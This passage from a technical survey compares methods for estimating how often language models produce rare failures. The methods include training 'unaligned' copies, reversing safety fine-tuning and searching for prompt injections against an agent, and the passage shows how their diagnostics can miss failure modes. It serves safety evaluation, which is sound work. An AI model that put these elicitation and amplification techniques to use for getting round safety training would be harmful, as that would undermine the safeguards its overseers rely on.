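A surrogate can also lead training away from part of the failure event. Its *recall* is the share of the failure event that it scores highly, and its *precision* is the share of high-scoring answers that are failures. Low recall causes training to miss failure modes, while low precision wastes samples on harmless answers, which count as zero in the estimate.

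Suppose that when an agent deletes important data, it types a shell command 40% of the time and calls a cloud service the other 60%. If the surrogate rewards only the shell command, the copy will rarely delete data through the cloud service, and a typical estimate will be about 60% too low. The penalty R(y) limits how far the copy concentrates on a few answers, but it can't restore a deletion method that the surrogate doesn't reward.

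Yang and colleagues therefore require high recall but not high precision. One way to get it is to reward a condition that every failure must meet. If failure means that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command, the surrogate can reward the command alone. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues trained a copy to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probability of related events. The error was lowest for "connect" alone and grew when the event also accepted other words or required additional ones. But a designer can only choose a condition shared by the routes to failure they have thought of.

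Training can lose a mode even when recall is high, because the copy, like a trained attacker, learns only from its own attempts.

The tests covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In 246 of them, the failure was one particular token appearing in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. One such token was the glitch token "SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT-2 produces in about one in a million 50-token continuations of "Once upon a time". The rarest events had probabilities of about one in a billion.

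For GPT-2 token events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, Iterative Unalignment used on average less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling, including training time, at every accuracy level compared. With 50-token answers, it needed about 1,100 samples after training to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed 92 million.

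The gains were much smaller for events that required three words. They reached 35-fold when the words had to appear in a fixed order and 11-fold when any order counted, because the proposal then has to cover all six orders. For the more common of these events, training took more compute than it saved. All the main tests used surrogates that fitted the event well, so the tests don't show how large the errors become when recall is low.

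Yang and colleagues measure errors in orders of magnitude because squared relative error hides underestimates. An estimate ten times too high has a squared relative error of 81, but the squared relative error of an estimate that is too low is at most 1, even if the estimate is zero. For one very rare token, "TheNitrome", the estimates were mostly too low and the worst of all those compared, yet squared error showed the largest improvement over plain sampling there.

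### Markov chains over whole answers

Dorman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, don't train a proposal. They sample from tilted distributions, which give an answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(b × g(y))

where p(y) is its probability under the model, g(y) is a score and b is the strength of the tilt. A Markov chain cuts the current answer at a random position and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that makes the answers follow the tilted distribution in the long run. Combining runs with different values of b gives probabilities under the original model.

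The search misses a failure mode when the chain can't reach it. If the answers for two kinds of failure differ from the first words onward, the chain has to rewrite almost the whole answer to move between them, and a fresh answer usually scores too low to be accepted.

Yang and colleagues ran both methods on five single-token events in GPT-2, giving the Markov chains 1.38 times as much computing time.

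| Token | Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.2 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 |
| atten | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 7.5 × 10^-6 | 7.4 × 10^-6 |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10^-6 | 2.4 × 10^-6 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 9.4 × 10^-8 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 1.3 × 10^-8 | 0 |

The chains never produced any of the three rarest tokens, and Yang and colleagues note that chains can miss tokens this way even when they pass a standard convergence check. The researchers used the same tilts for every event, so tuning the tilts for each one might improve the results. An estimate of zero is at least easy to notice, but chains that had found only one of two modes would have returned an ordinary-looking number.

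### Reallocating samples among unfinished answers

*Weighted Ensemble*, a relative of multilevel splitting, comes from physical simulation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt it to text:

1. The model extends N unfinished answers by a few tokens. Each answer carries a weight, which starts at 1/N.
2. The algorithm sorts the answers into bins that are meant to have similar chances of ending in failure.
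3. It gives every occupied bin about the same number of answers by redrawing at random from those already there, then divides the bin's total weight equally among them.
4. It repeats these steps until the answers are complete, and adds up the weights of the failures.

If 95 of 100 answers are in a harmless-looking bin and 5 are in a suspicious one, step 3 puts 50 in each. Each answer then has a weight of 0.019 in the harmless-looking bin and 0.001 in the suspicious one. Ten times as many continuations will now start from the suspicious bin. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the algorithm chooses the bins.

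All the text comes from the original model, so no proposal can neglect a mode. But a mode can still drop out at the start, if none of the N answers heads toward it, or in step 3, if an answer heading for an unsuspected failure is in a bin with harmless ones. One such answer among the 95 has a 59% chance of disappearing when the algorithm redraws 50. The estimate remains unbiased because each surviving copy counts for 0.019 instead of 0.01, which on average makes up for the runs in which the answer disappears.

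Liu and colleagues sort answers by the model's activations at first and later by the failure score of the text so far. They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often one opening leads to a toxic story (about 1.2 × 10^-5). The best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same variance. Sorting by the toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many as plain sampling, and random bins needed more than five times as many. Even for the best version, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.6 times the average estimate, so the estimate from a single run is unreliable.

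In another experiment, they ran several methods with a strict definition of toxicity and then reused the same samples for looser definitions. The table shows the errors of Weighted Ensemble and Angell and colleagues' activation-steering method.

| Toxicity threshold | Reference probability | Activation steering | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 × 10^-5 | 3% too high | 4% too low |
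| 4.5 | 6.6 × 10^-5 | 20% too low | 3% too high |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 36% too low | 1% too low |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10^-4 | 58% too low | 1% too low |

The steered proposal was accurate for the failures it was built to find but missed more than half of the larger set of failures. An auditor who starts with an idea of failure that is too narrow could make the same error without changing the definition.

### Extrapolating along safety fine-tuning

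Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made a failure rare, reversing the change should make it common again. For a possible next token u after the text h, they define

d(u | h) = log p_before(u | h) − log p_after(u | h)

and a family of models

log p_α(u | h) = log p_before(u | h) + α d(u | h) − log Z

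where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the model before fine-tuning. Positive values exaggerate the reversal.

A scan of unlabelled outputs picks a value α* at which failures should be common but not yet close to their maximum rate. Only there does the method need labels, typically for 1,024 outputs. The share of failures gives the rate P*. The slope s, which measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, comes from the same failures. For each one, the method adds up over its tokens

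d(chosen token | h) − average of d over all possible next tokens

and s is the mean of these sums. The estimate for the model at α = β is then

P(β) = P* × exp((β − α*) × s)

If 12% of outputs fail at α* = 4.5 and s = 1.6, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.6), or about 1.8 × 10^-5. As a cross-check, the method also reweights the same failures using importance sampling.

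Amplification misses a failure mode if reversing the fine-tuning doesn't make it more common. Suppose failure A has a probability of 10^-6 in the fine-tuned model and becomes e² (about 7.4) times as common with each unit of α, while failure B stays at 10^-4. At α = 4.5, a batch of 1,024 outputs would contain about 61 cases of A and probably none of B. Extrapolation and reweighting would both give about 10^-6, so cross-checking them would reveal no disagreement, even though the true failure rate is about 100 times higher.

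Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model wrote a function to read YAML, a configuration file format, and fine-tuning taught it to use a loader that is safe for untrusted files. In the two most heavily fine-tuned versions, every failure found by direct sampling used the safe loader but didn't handle a particular error. The amplified failures included few or no programs of this kind.

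The table gives five of their twelve results for complete functions. Overlap is the share of directly sampled failures whose program also appeared in the amplified samples. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Task and version | Direct rate (failures counted) | Overlap | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 1.2 × 10^-4 (21) | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
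| YAML, training step 8 | 1.0 × 10^-4 (5) | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| YAML, training step 9 | 8.0 × 10^-5 (8) | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier version | 3.9 × 10^-3 (20) | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, earlier version | 7.2 × 10^-3 (37) | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

For the later encryption version, reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, and the top of its 95% interval was only 2% of the direct rate. This shows the behaviour described by the underestimation theorem in a real language model. Extrapolation came much closer, although it sampled none of the programs responsible. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the slope comes from other failures. The estimate is right only if the logarithm of the total rate happens to follow a nearly straight line. For YAML at step 9 it didn't, and the estimate was about eight times too low.

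More amplification can make reweighting worse. When the researchers increased α by three units beyond the chosen value, the median error hardly changed, but one estimate became 283 times too low. The new batch lacked a single code sequence that had supplied 99% of the estimate at a slightly lower α.

Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct rate. Twenty-nine of the 41 cases were short expressions whose failures take a single form, so most of the tests couldn't reveal a missing mode. The count also excludes a task for which the method gave no estimate because more than half the amplified outputs failed. Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after obtaining the direct counts for the task. Without it, the extrapolated estimates for the task's two versions would have been 11 and 71 times too high.

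### From sampled queries to deployment

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a sample of queries to a much larger deployment. They estimate the elicitation probability of each query in the sample and look at the highest values. They then use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size, to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in the deployment.

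This kind of forecast can anticipate more extreme versions of what the sample contains. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-5, the worst of 1,000 has 10^-4, and the worst of 10,000 has 10^-3. If the pattern continues, we would expect the worst of 100,000 to have a probability of 10^-2, even though nobody has tried that query.

The forecast can be far too low if a rare, separate kind of query produces the failure much more often than the rest. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a kind that produces the failure half the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none, so the forecast stays at 10^-2. But 100,000 queries in deployment would include about two of them, making the worst elicitation probability 0.5. This kind would also account for about 85% of the total failure probability. No choice of curve can fix the forecast, because the sample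 contains no queries of this kind. A sample would need about 150,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### What the estimates were checked against

Checking the accuracy of an estimate requires a reliable reference value, but many of the reference values are based on only a few failures. The table shows some of the rare events in these tests, with the relative standard error of each reference value.

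| Source | Failure event | Reference probability | Basis | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu | Token is the top choice | 10^-9 | About 4 cases in 4.3 billion inputs | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues | Token appears in the answer | 1.1 × 10^-9 | Next-token probabilities in 1 million answers | 1.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | High profanity score | 6.3 × 10^-5 | 32 cases in 512,000 answers | 18% |
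| Liu and colleagues | High toxicity score | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 13 cases in 1 million answers | 28% |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Code fails a security test | 8.0 × 10^-5 | 8 cases in 100,000 answers | 35% |

For the toxic-story test in the table, Liu and colleagues report average errors of 1% to 4% for their best versions of Weighted Ensemble. The reference itself could easily be off by 28%, so we can't tell from such small differences which version is more accurate.

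Most of the events are also far simpler than the failures people worry about. Tokens and scores define nearly all of them, and Jones and colleagues use keywords to stand in for harmful information. Liu and colleagues did test harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, using a learned judge, but their three main examples had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure easily. The tests on faulty code mostly concerned probabilities above one in 100,000.

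The very precise reference for single tokens depends on a shortcut. Instead of waiting for the token v to appear, Yang and colleagues take ordinary answers and add up, over the positions ℓ,

Σ p(v | text before ℓ) × 1[v has not appeared before ℓ]

The average of this sum equals the probability that v appears somewhere in the answer. Every ordinary answer therefore contributes information, even if it doesn't contain v. The shortcut makes importance sampling unnecessary when it works, but few realistic failures allow anything like it.

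Even this reference could miss a mode. Suppose one answer in 100 million begins with a phrase that almost always leads to the token, and all other routes to the token have a combined probability of 10^-9. The phrase would add about 10^-8, making the true probability about 11 times higher. A million ordinary answers would have only about a 1% chance of including the phrase, so the reference would probably stay near 10^-9 with a small standard error. A method that found the phrase and estimated the probability correctly would then appear too high by a factor of about 11.

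## What importance weights can and cannot reveal

Real failures rarely have a reference probability to compare against, so people usually judge an importance-sampling estimate by the sample that produced it. The standard diagnostics measure how evenly the importance weights are spread over the draws. Uneven weights suggest that the estimate is unreliable, but even weights are weak evidence that it is right, because failures that the proposal never drew have no weights.

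### Effective sample size

Let v_i be the contribution of draw i to the estimate, equal to its importance weight if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. The *effective sample size* (ESS) is

ESS = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i²

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted failures that the sample is equivalent to. Fifty failures with equal weights have an ESS of 50. If one has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, the ESS drops to about 1.1.

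With n draws, the ESS and the reported relative standard error are linked by

(relative standard error)² = 1/ESS − 1/n

An ESS of 400 in a very large sample therefore means a standard error of about 5%, so reporting both numbers provides no more evidence than reporting one.

The more common version of ESS uses the weights of all draws, not just the failures. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows why this is unsuitable for rare events. In plain sampling, every weight is 1, so this ESS equals n even if the sample contains no failures. It can also be far too low. A Gaussian centred at 4 is a good proposal for estimating how often a standard Gaussian exceeds 4, but the ESS over all draws tends to about one nine-millionth of n. The paper suggests weighting by the quantity of interest, which for a failure probability gives the formula above.

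The computed effective sample size (ESS) can never fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. And because the formula doesn't account for where the draws are, a thousand copies of one draw have an ESS of 1,000.

### A perfect score with most failures missing

Let P be the total failure probability and f the true failure distribution, so f(x) = p(x)/P for every failure x. Suppose the proposal copies f exactly on a part of the failure event that holds a share ω of the total, and never draws anything else. Its probabilities there are q(x) = f(x)/ω, which gives

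v = p(x)/q(x) = P f(x) / (f(x)/ω) = ωP for every draw

ESS = (nωP)² / (n(ωP)²) = n

The ESS is perfect for every value of ω. With ω = 0.13, the estimate leaves out 87% of the total failure probability, but its reported standard error is zero.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves this result for samplers in general and tests it on a target made of eight well-separated Gaussians in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one of them had an ESS between 0.979n and 0.996n while missing 87% of the target's probability. The same thing happened with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn random noise into samples whose probabilities they can compute. Trained flows that reached two of the eight Gaussians had an ESS above 0.9n while missing between 78% and 87% of the target's probability.

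An approximate copy is enough to produce a high ESS. If the logarithm of the proposal's probability is within δ of the ideal value everywhere on the covered part, Xu shows that the ESS tends to at least e^(−4δ) × n. For δ = 0.05, that is 82% of n, however much of the target the proposal misses. A sampler that covers the whole target but fits it poorly can easily have a lower ESS than one that fits a small part of it well. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, call a high ESS with missing modes a "fake ESS".

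### Lost support and wrong proportions

A proposal can neglect a mode completely or just draw from it too rarely. Write f_j for the share of true failures in mode j and q_j for the share of the proposal's failing draws there. Xu measures the total shortfall as

Σ max(f_j − q_j, 0)

and splits it in two. *Lost support* is the part from modes with q_j = 0, and *wrong proportions* is the part from modes that the proposal reaches too rarely.

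Sampling modes in the wrong proportions lowers the ESS, as long as the run includes draws from the undersampled mode. Suppose two modes each hold half of the total failure probability, and the proposal is accurate within each. The table shows how a run of 1,000 failing draws changes as the proposal samples the second mode less often.

| Share of draws in the second mode | Long-run ESS | Chance that the run misses the mode |
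|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% of draws | Practically zero |
| 1% | 4% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 0.004% | 99% |

As the proposal gives the second mode less probability, the ESS falls, but it rises to 100% in a run that misses the mode entirely. In the last row, the proposal still covers both modes, but a run of this length is very unlikely to sample the second. The same happens with the Gaussian centred at 4 when most failures lie at −3 or below. A typical run of 10,000 draws has an ESS of about 1,800, although the true value is below one hundred-millionth of a draw.

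Lost support is a more serious error than wrong proportions when estimating a failure probability, because importance weights can correct the proportions but can't recover failures the search never samples. Wrong proportions matter more to someone who uses the raw, unweighted attacks to judge which kinds of failure are common.

### Comparing normalizing constants

Lost support makes the estimate too low by a predictable amount:

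average estimate = P × (1 − lost support)

An independent estimate of P would therefore reveal the loss. Researchers who train samplers call this comparing normalizing constants, because dividing the failures' probabilities p(x) by P makes them add up to 1.

The comparison can't detect whether the proposal divides its draws among the modes in the wrong proportions, because its average estimate is exactly P as long as it reaches every mode. Xu demonstrated this by building samplers with known errors. In the table, the gap is how far the sampler's own estimate falls below either the exact constant or one estimated by sequential Monte Carlo, a method related to multilevel splitting.

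| Sampler | Lost support | Wrong proportions | ESS | Gap to exact constant | Gap to estimated constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 modes, the two rarest dropped | 10.4% | 0% | 100% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Same, with the other six equally likely | 10.4% | 5.9% | 94% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| 32 modes, all equally likely | 0% | 64% | 14% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 32 modes, common ones exaggerated | 0% | 54% | 1.3% | −3.7% | 0% |

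The first row has a perfect ESS despite the lost modes, and the third has almost no gap although nearly two thirds of the probability is in the wrong place. Together, the two diagnostics would catch both errors, but only if the independent estimate is good. Sequential Monte Carlo found just over half of the lost support in the first two rows. Xu notes that such estimates are often too low when computing time is short, so the comparison tends to suggest that nothing is missing.

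When failures are rare, plain sampling is usually too weak to serve as an independent check on a search's estimate. Suppose a search estimates the failure probability at 10^-8, and a million ordinary draws contain no failure. Those draws only show, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is below about 3 × 10^-6, so the search could have missed more than 99% of the failure probability.

Both errors occur in trained samplers as well as constructed ones. Xu trained one type of neural sampler on the 32-mode problem under two settings. The sampler reached a single mode and lost 57% of the probability with one setting, and reached all 32 modes but had 56% of it in the wrong proportions with the other. This type of sampler can't compute the probability of its own draws, so neither ESS nor the comparison of constants can be used.

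### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

The variance of an importance-sampling estimate comes from two sources, and they are not equally easy to measure. Let r be the share of the proposal's draws that fail, and let q_F be the distribution of those failing draws. Yang and colleagues write the variance as

(P²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where

χ² = average over q_F of (f(x)/q_F(x) − 1)²

They call the first term in the square brackets *event scarcity* and the second *weight dispersion*. Event scarcity is large when few draws fail, and weight dispersion is large when the failing draws occur in different proportions from true failures. In plain sampling, r = P and χ² = 0, so all the variance comes from scarcity. The ideal proposal draws only failures, in their true proportions, which makes both terms zero.

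Event scarcity is easy to estimate by counting the failing draws. Weight dispersion is harder to estimate because its largest terms come from failures that the proposal rarely draws. In a toy example from Yang and colleagues, the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure event, so most batches contain nothing from the other side and the measured χ² is far below its true value. In the two-mode example above, when 0.1% of failing draws come from the second mode, the true χ² is about 249, but 88% of batches of 128 failing draws would miss that mode and give a measured value of zero.

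The KL divergence from q_F to f is easier to estimate reliably in the toy example. Its terms are largest for failures that the proposal draws too often, and these appear in nearly every batch, so estimates cluster near the true value. This is one reason Iterative Unalignment uses a KL penalty.

A user can't rely on measuring this divergence to detect a missing mode, because computing it requires f, and therefore P. In the two-mode example, a batch that misses the second mode gives an estimate of about P/2. If the user substitutes that estimate for P, the measured divergence is zero, when its true value is about 0.69. Yang and colleagues treat the ESS only as rough feedback during training, and warn that failures absent from the sample can make the true χ² arbitrarily large while the measured ESS stays high.

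### Forward measures

The ESS looks very different when the draws come from the true failure distribution instead of the proposal. As a share of n, the long-run ESS equals

1 / (average normalized weight of a true failure)

where the normalized weight is again the importance weight divided by P. Estimating the ESS from the proposal's draws gives the *reverse* ESS, and estimating it from true failures gives the *forward* ESS. Both aim at the same number, but one true failure to which the proposal gives almost no probability is enough to bring the forward estimate close to zero.

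*Gradients should stay on Path* (Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) compares reverse and forward effective sample size (ESS) for normalizing flows trained on a two-mode physics problem, a quantum particle that can sit in either of two wells. For paths with eight time steps, flows trained in the usual way had an average reverse ESS of 0.99 and a forward ESS of 0.03. With 64 time steps, all five training methods had a reverse ESS of at least 0.90 and a forward ESS that rounded to zero.

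A few failures from real use can show that the proposal misses a large failure mode. If the missed mode accounts for half of the failure probability, five independent failures from real use have a 97% chance of including at least one from that mode. Reichherzer and colleagues did a simple check of this kind when they compared directly sampled failures with amplified ones.

Failures are hard to collect by ordinary sampling. Getting five takes about five million draws if the failure probability is 10^-6, and five billion if it is 10^-9. The same draws also give a direct estimate of the probability, with a relative standard error of about 45%. That would be precise enough to expose a large underestimate, so the forward ESS adds little for detecting one. It is more useful for finding which failures the proposal neglects.

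True samples are scarce even in research on samplers. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) had them for only five of the twelve target distributions in its benchmark. Substitutes are risky because they can have gaps of their own. Feng and colleagues warn that if the substitute and the trained flow both miss the same mode, the omission can't be detected from the data. Incident reports could have the same problem, since they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

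### Estimated variance and the largest weight

Many users of importance sampling keep drawing samples until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that this stopping rule is unsound. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every target and proposal to which importance sampling applies. But the number of samples a problem needs can be arbitrarily large, so a low estimated variance doesn't show that the estimate has converged.

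The theorem shows that the test can mislead in principle, but for ε = 0.1 the guaranteed sample size is about 2 × 10^303, so the theorem can't be used to predict how soon this will happen in practice. It also concerns the absolute variance, and Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof for normalized versions such as the ESS. Xu's result on exact copies of a subset covers the ESS more directly. Still, the problem appears in ordinary examples. When Chatterjee and Diaconis used 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the estimated standard deviation looked small while the estimate was still wrong.

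They considered estimating the KL divergence between target and proposal instead, since it determines roughly how many draws are needed. They expect that to fail for the same reason, because the divergence would itself be an importance-sampling estimate. Their alternative is the share of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest draw:

Q = max w_i / Σ w_i

The user averages Q over repeated samples of the same size and accepts that size if the average is below, say, 0.01. Before convergence, one or two huge weights typically dominate the sum, so Q is large. For random paths through a 10 × 10 grid, the average was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and tiny at 100,000.

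This test wouldn't catch a missing mode either. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that Q must become small if the estimate converges, but their argument for the reverse requires the logarithms of the weights to cluster around one value under the target. Two modes with very different weights break that condition. In their own counterexample, the proposal picks uniformly from N points, while the target puts slightly more than half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With a billion points and 10,000 draws, only about one run in 100,000 includes the heavy point. In a typical run, every weight is 1/2, so Q is 0.0001, one hundredth of the suggested threshold, yet the estimate is half the true value.

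### The effective number of proposals

A mixture proposal can also look broader than it is. Five separately trained attackers may all have settled on the same trick, and the ESS wouldn't show it. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, propose a diagnostic for this, the *effective number of proposals* (ENP):

ENP = 1 / Σ s_k² ρ_k

Here s_k is component k's share of the total weight, and ρ_k measures its redundancy. ρ_k is computed by dividing the total weight near each of component k's draws by the weight that component k alone contributes there. The ratio is 1 if no other component draws nearby, and 5 if five equal components all draw from the same place. In the second case, every s_k is 1/5, and the ENP is 1 / (5 × (1/25) × 5) = 1.

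In a test on a target with five modes, the effective sample size (ESS) was 79% of the draws and the ENP was 5 when there was one component at each mode. When all five components were at the same mode, the ESS fell only to 73%, but the ENP fell to 1.

However, the ENP doesn't count the target's modes. In another test, 50 components started in the same place and adapted over 40 rounds. They reached 3.6 of the five modes on average, while the ENP was 4.5. Moving 40% of the components whenever the ENP fell below 2.5 raised the average number of modes reached to 4.9. Some of the new positions came from random draws over the whole search area, so the ENP showed when to look elsewhere but not where. An ENP of 5 also wouldn't show whether a sixth mode exists.

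Applying the ENP to attackers would also require a measure of similarity between texts. An encoder could provide one, but it would have the same weaknesses as it does in a novelty bonus.

The table summarizes how to read each diagnostic.

| Diagnostic | What a bad value shows | What a good value does not show |
|---|---|---|
| ESS over failures, or relative standard error | A few draws dominate the estimate | That the proposal reached every mode |
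| ESS over all draws | The proposal is far from the deployment distribution, which may be deliberate | That the sample contains any failures |
| Estimated variance | The estimate is still imprecise | That the estimate has converged |
| Share of the heaviest draw | More draws are needed | That no heavy region remains undrawn |
| Comparison of normalizing constants | The proposal has lost failures, or the independent estimate is too high | That the proportions are right, or that the independent estimate found every mode |
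| Forward ESS | The proposal neglects failures that occur in use | That it covers modes absent from the true failures used |
| Effective number of proposals | Components duplicate one another, or a few carry most of the weight | That the components together cover every mode |

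## Looking for missed modes with a second search

Diagnostics like the effective sample size can't detect a failure mode that the search never reached, but a second search might find it. The second search doesn't have to sample the mode accurately, because one failure from that mode and a rough idea of its probability are enough to show that the original estimate is too low.

In the earlier example, a Gaussian disturbance causes failure at 4 or above and at −3 or below, and the proposal centred at 4 gave an estimate of 0.0000317. If a second search finds a single failure at −3, the probability of the missed failures can be roughly calculated. The density at −3 is 0.00443, and its logarithm falls by about 3 per unit further out. If everything below −3 also fails, those failures have a probability of about 0.00443 / 3 = 0.00148. The true figure is 0.00135, so the rough calculation is about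 9% too high, which is accurate enough to show that the first estimate was far too low. It was too low by a factor of 44.

### Xu's check

Xu developed this idea into a check for trained samplers. It requires a formula for the target distribution, correct up to a constant factor, and the formula's first and second derivatives. The check has three steps:

1. Start an optimizer from many widely spread random positions and let each run climb to a peak of the target. Finish each climb with a method that uses curvature as well as slope.
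2. Merge runs that reached the same peak, and estimate the probability mass around each peak from its height and width.
3. Draw from the sampler, assign each draw to the nearest peak, and compare each peak's share of the draws with its share of the mass.

The curvature method in step 1 is essential. When an optimizer used only slopes on a stretched target, runs that belonged to the same peak ended about 18 units apart, and many stopped at points that weren't peaks. Step 2 would then have counted one mode several times.

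For a peak at x*, the estimated mass is

mass = t(x*) × (2π)^(d/2) / √(det A)

where t is the target, d the number of dimensions and A the matrix of second derivatives of −log t at the peak. Narrow peaks have a large det A and therefore little mass. Let f_j be peak j's share of the total mass and q_j its share of the sampler's draws. The estimated missing mass is

Σ max(f_j − q_j, 0)

which covers both lost support and wrong proportions. The formula treats every peak as a Gaussian, but if this makes all the masses wrong by the same factor, the error cancels in the shares.

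In a two-dimensional illustration, the sampler reproduced two of the target's six peaks exactly and never visited the other four, which held 46% of the probability. The check found all six peaks and also estimated the missing probability at 46%.

Xu then tested the check on three 16-dimensional targets. The table shows the average error in the estimated missing mass, which lies between 0 and 1, and how many of five runs passed the check's own test of whether its search was complete.

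| Target | Error, 256 restarts | Passed | Error, 1,024 restarts | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gaussians | 0.0183 | 1 of 5 | 0.0001 | 3 of 5 |
| 32 modes | 0.0014 | 1 of 5 | 0.0014 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 modes, rotated and stretched | 0.0008 | 0 of 5 | 0.0007 | 5 of 5 |

With 256 restarts, the check took 2.7% of the time needed to train the sampler. Sequential Monte Carlo took between 70% and 282% of the training time and was not clearly more accurate on any of the targets. The check's speed advantage shrinks in higher dimensions because computing the curvature takes longer. At 128 dimensions, the check took 19% of the training time, and Xu expects it to take as long as training at about 700 dimensions.

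The mass formula assumes a smooth peak, so it often needs replacing for failure probabilities. The most likely failure usually lies on the edge of the failure event, as −3 does in the example. For a problem like the drone's, the probability of each dominating point's half-space could serve as the local mass.

### The growth test

The check can only compare peaks that its search has found. Xu therefore tests whether the search is still finding more, using two ratios:

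W(R) / W(R/4) and N(R) / N(R/4)

W(R) is the total mass of the modes found with R restarts, and N(R) is their number. A run passes if both ratios are below 1.1 and less than 5% of the mass lies in modes that only one restart reached. A larger share in such modes is a warning sign, an idea related to methods for estimating unseen classes. Xu chose these thresholds by judgement and doesn't claim that they suit other problems.

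Of 60 runs with different targets, budgets and seeds, 16 passed the test, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. Many accurate runs failed the test, so failing it often means only that the search should continue. At 256 restarts, only 2 of 15 runs passed, compared with 13 of 15 at 1,024. An accurate estimate may therefore take 2.7% of the training compute, but one that also passes the test usually takes about 10%.

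The remaining run that passed was badly wrong. On the target with eight Gaussians, a search can find the same four modes with R/4 restarts as with R. The discovered mass then looks stable, with a ratio of 1.000, but in the case Xu describes the estimate was off by 0.29. Checking the number of modes as well as the mass eliminated three of four such false passes, but it can't help when the larger search finds no new modes.

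### Two limits of the check

No finite number of queries can guarantee that a search has found every mode. Xu's proof takes any completed search and adds a new peak to the target, far from every point the search examined. The peak changes the target and its derivatives at those points by less than the computer's precision, so the search would run exactly as before and return the same answer. Yet the new peak can hold any share of the total probability below 100%.

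The other limit concerns modes that are hard to reach. If a single restart reaches a mode with probability α, then R restarts all miss it with probability

(1 − α)^R

For α = 1/10,000 and R = 1,024, the search has a 90% chance of never reaching the mode. A mode that the search never reaches affects neither the estimate nor the growth test, so the check gives no warning. The search would need about 30,000 restarts to have a 95% chance of reaching this mode.

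A mode can hold much of the probability and still be hard to reach. Xu ran the search on a simulated cluster of 13 atoms, which has about 1,500 stable arrangements. At the highest temperature tested, about seven arrangements held 90% of the probability weight found in 6,000 restarts, but the first 500 restarts found only 3% of that weight. The missing weight was in broad, shallow modes that the optimizer seldom reached.

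### What carries over to language models

Prompts and answers are discrete, so they have no curvature from which to calculate a mass, and Xu excludes discrete samplers from the check. A confirmed failure of a new kind still shows that the first search missed something, but it is harder to tell how much.

With the prompt fixed, there is a simple lower bound. Take the opening words of the newly found harmful answer, compute their probability under the model, and sample continuations from there. Then

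failure probability ≥ P(opening) × share of continuations that fail

If the opening has a probability of 2 × 10^-6 and 40 of 100 continuations fail, the failure probability is about 8 × 10^-7 or more. A first estimate of 10^-8 would then be about 80 times too low. When the new failure depends on an unusual prompt, nobody can compute that prompt's probability, but evaluators can count similar prompts in logged conversations.

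The growth test also applies if it counts kinds of failure instead of successful attacks. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Across five seeds and two configurations, single runs produced between 0 and 16 alerts, most of them probably false. In another experiment, the search found four types of attack with 20 differently seeded agents and still only four with 100, while the number of attacks kept rising, to 54. The attack count alone would have suggested that the search was still finding new kinds of failure. However, the types came from the researchers' detector, so the plateau isn't evidence about attacks that the detector couldn't recognize.

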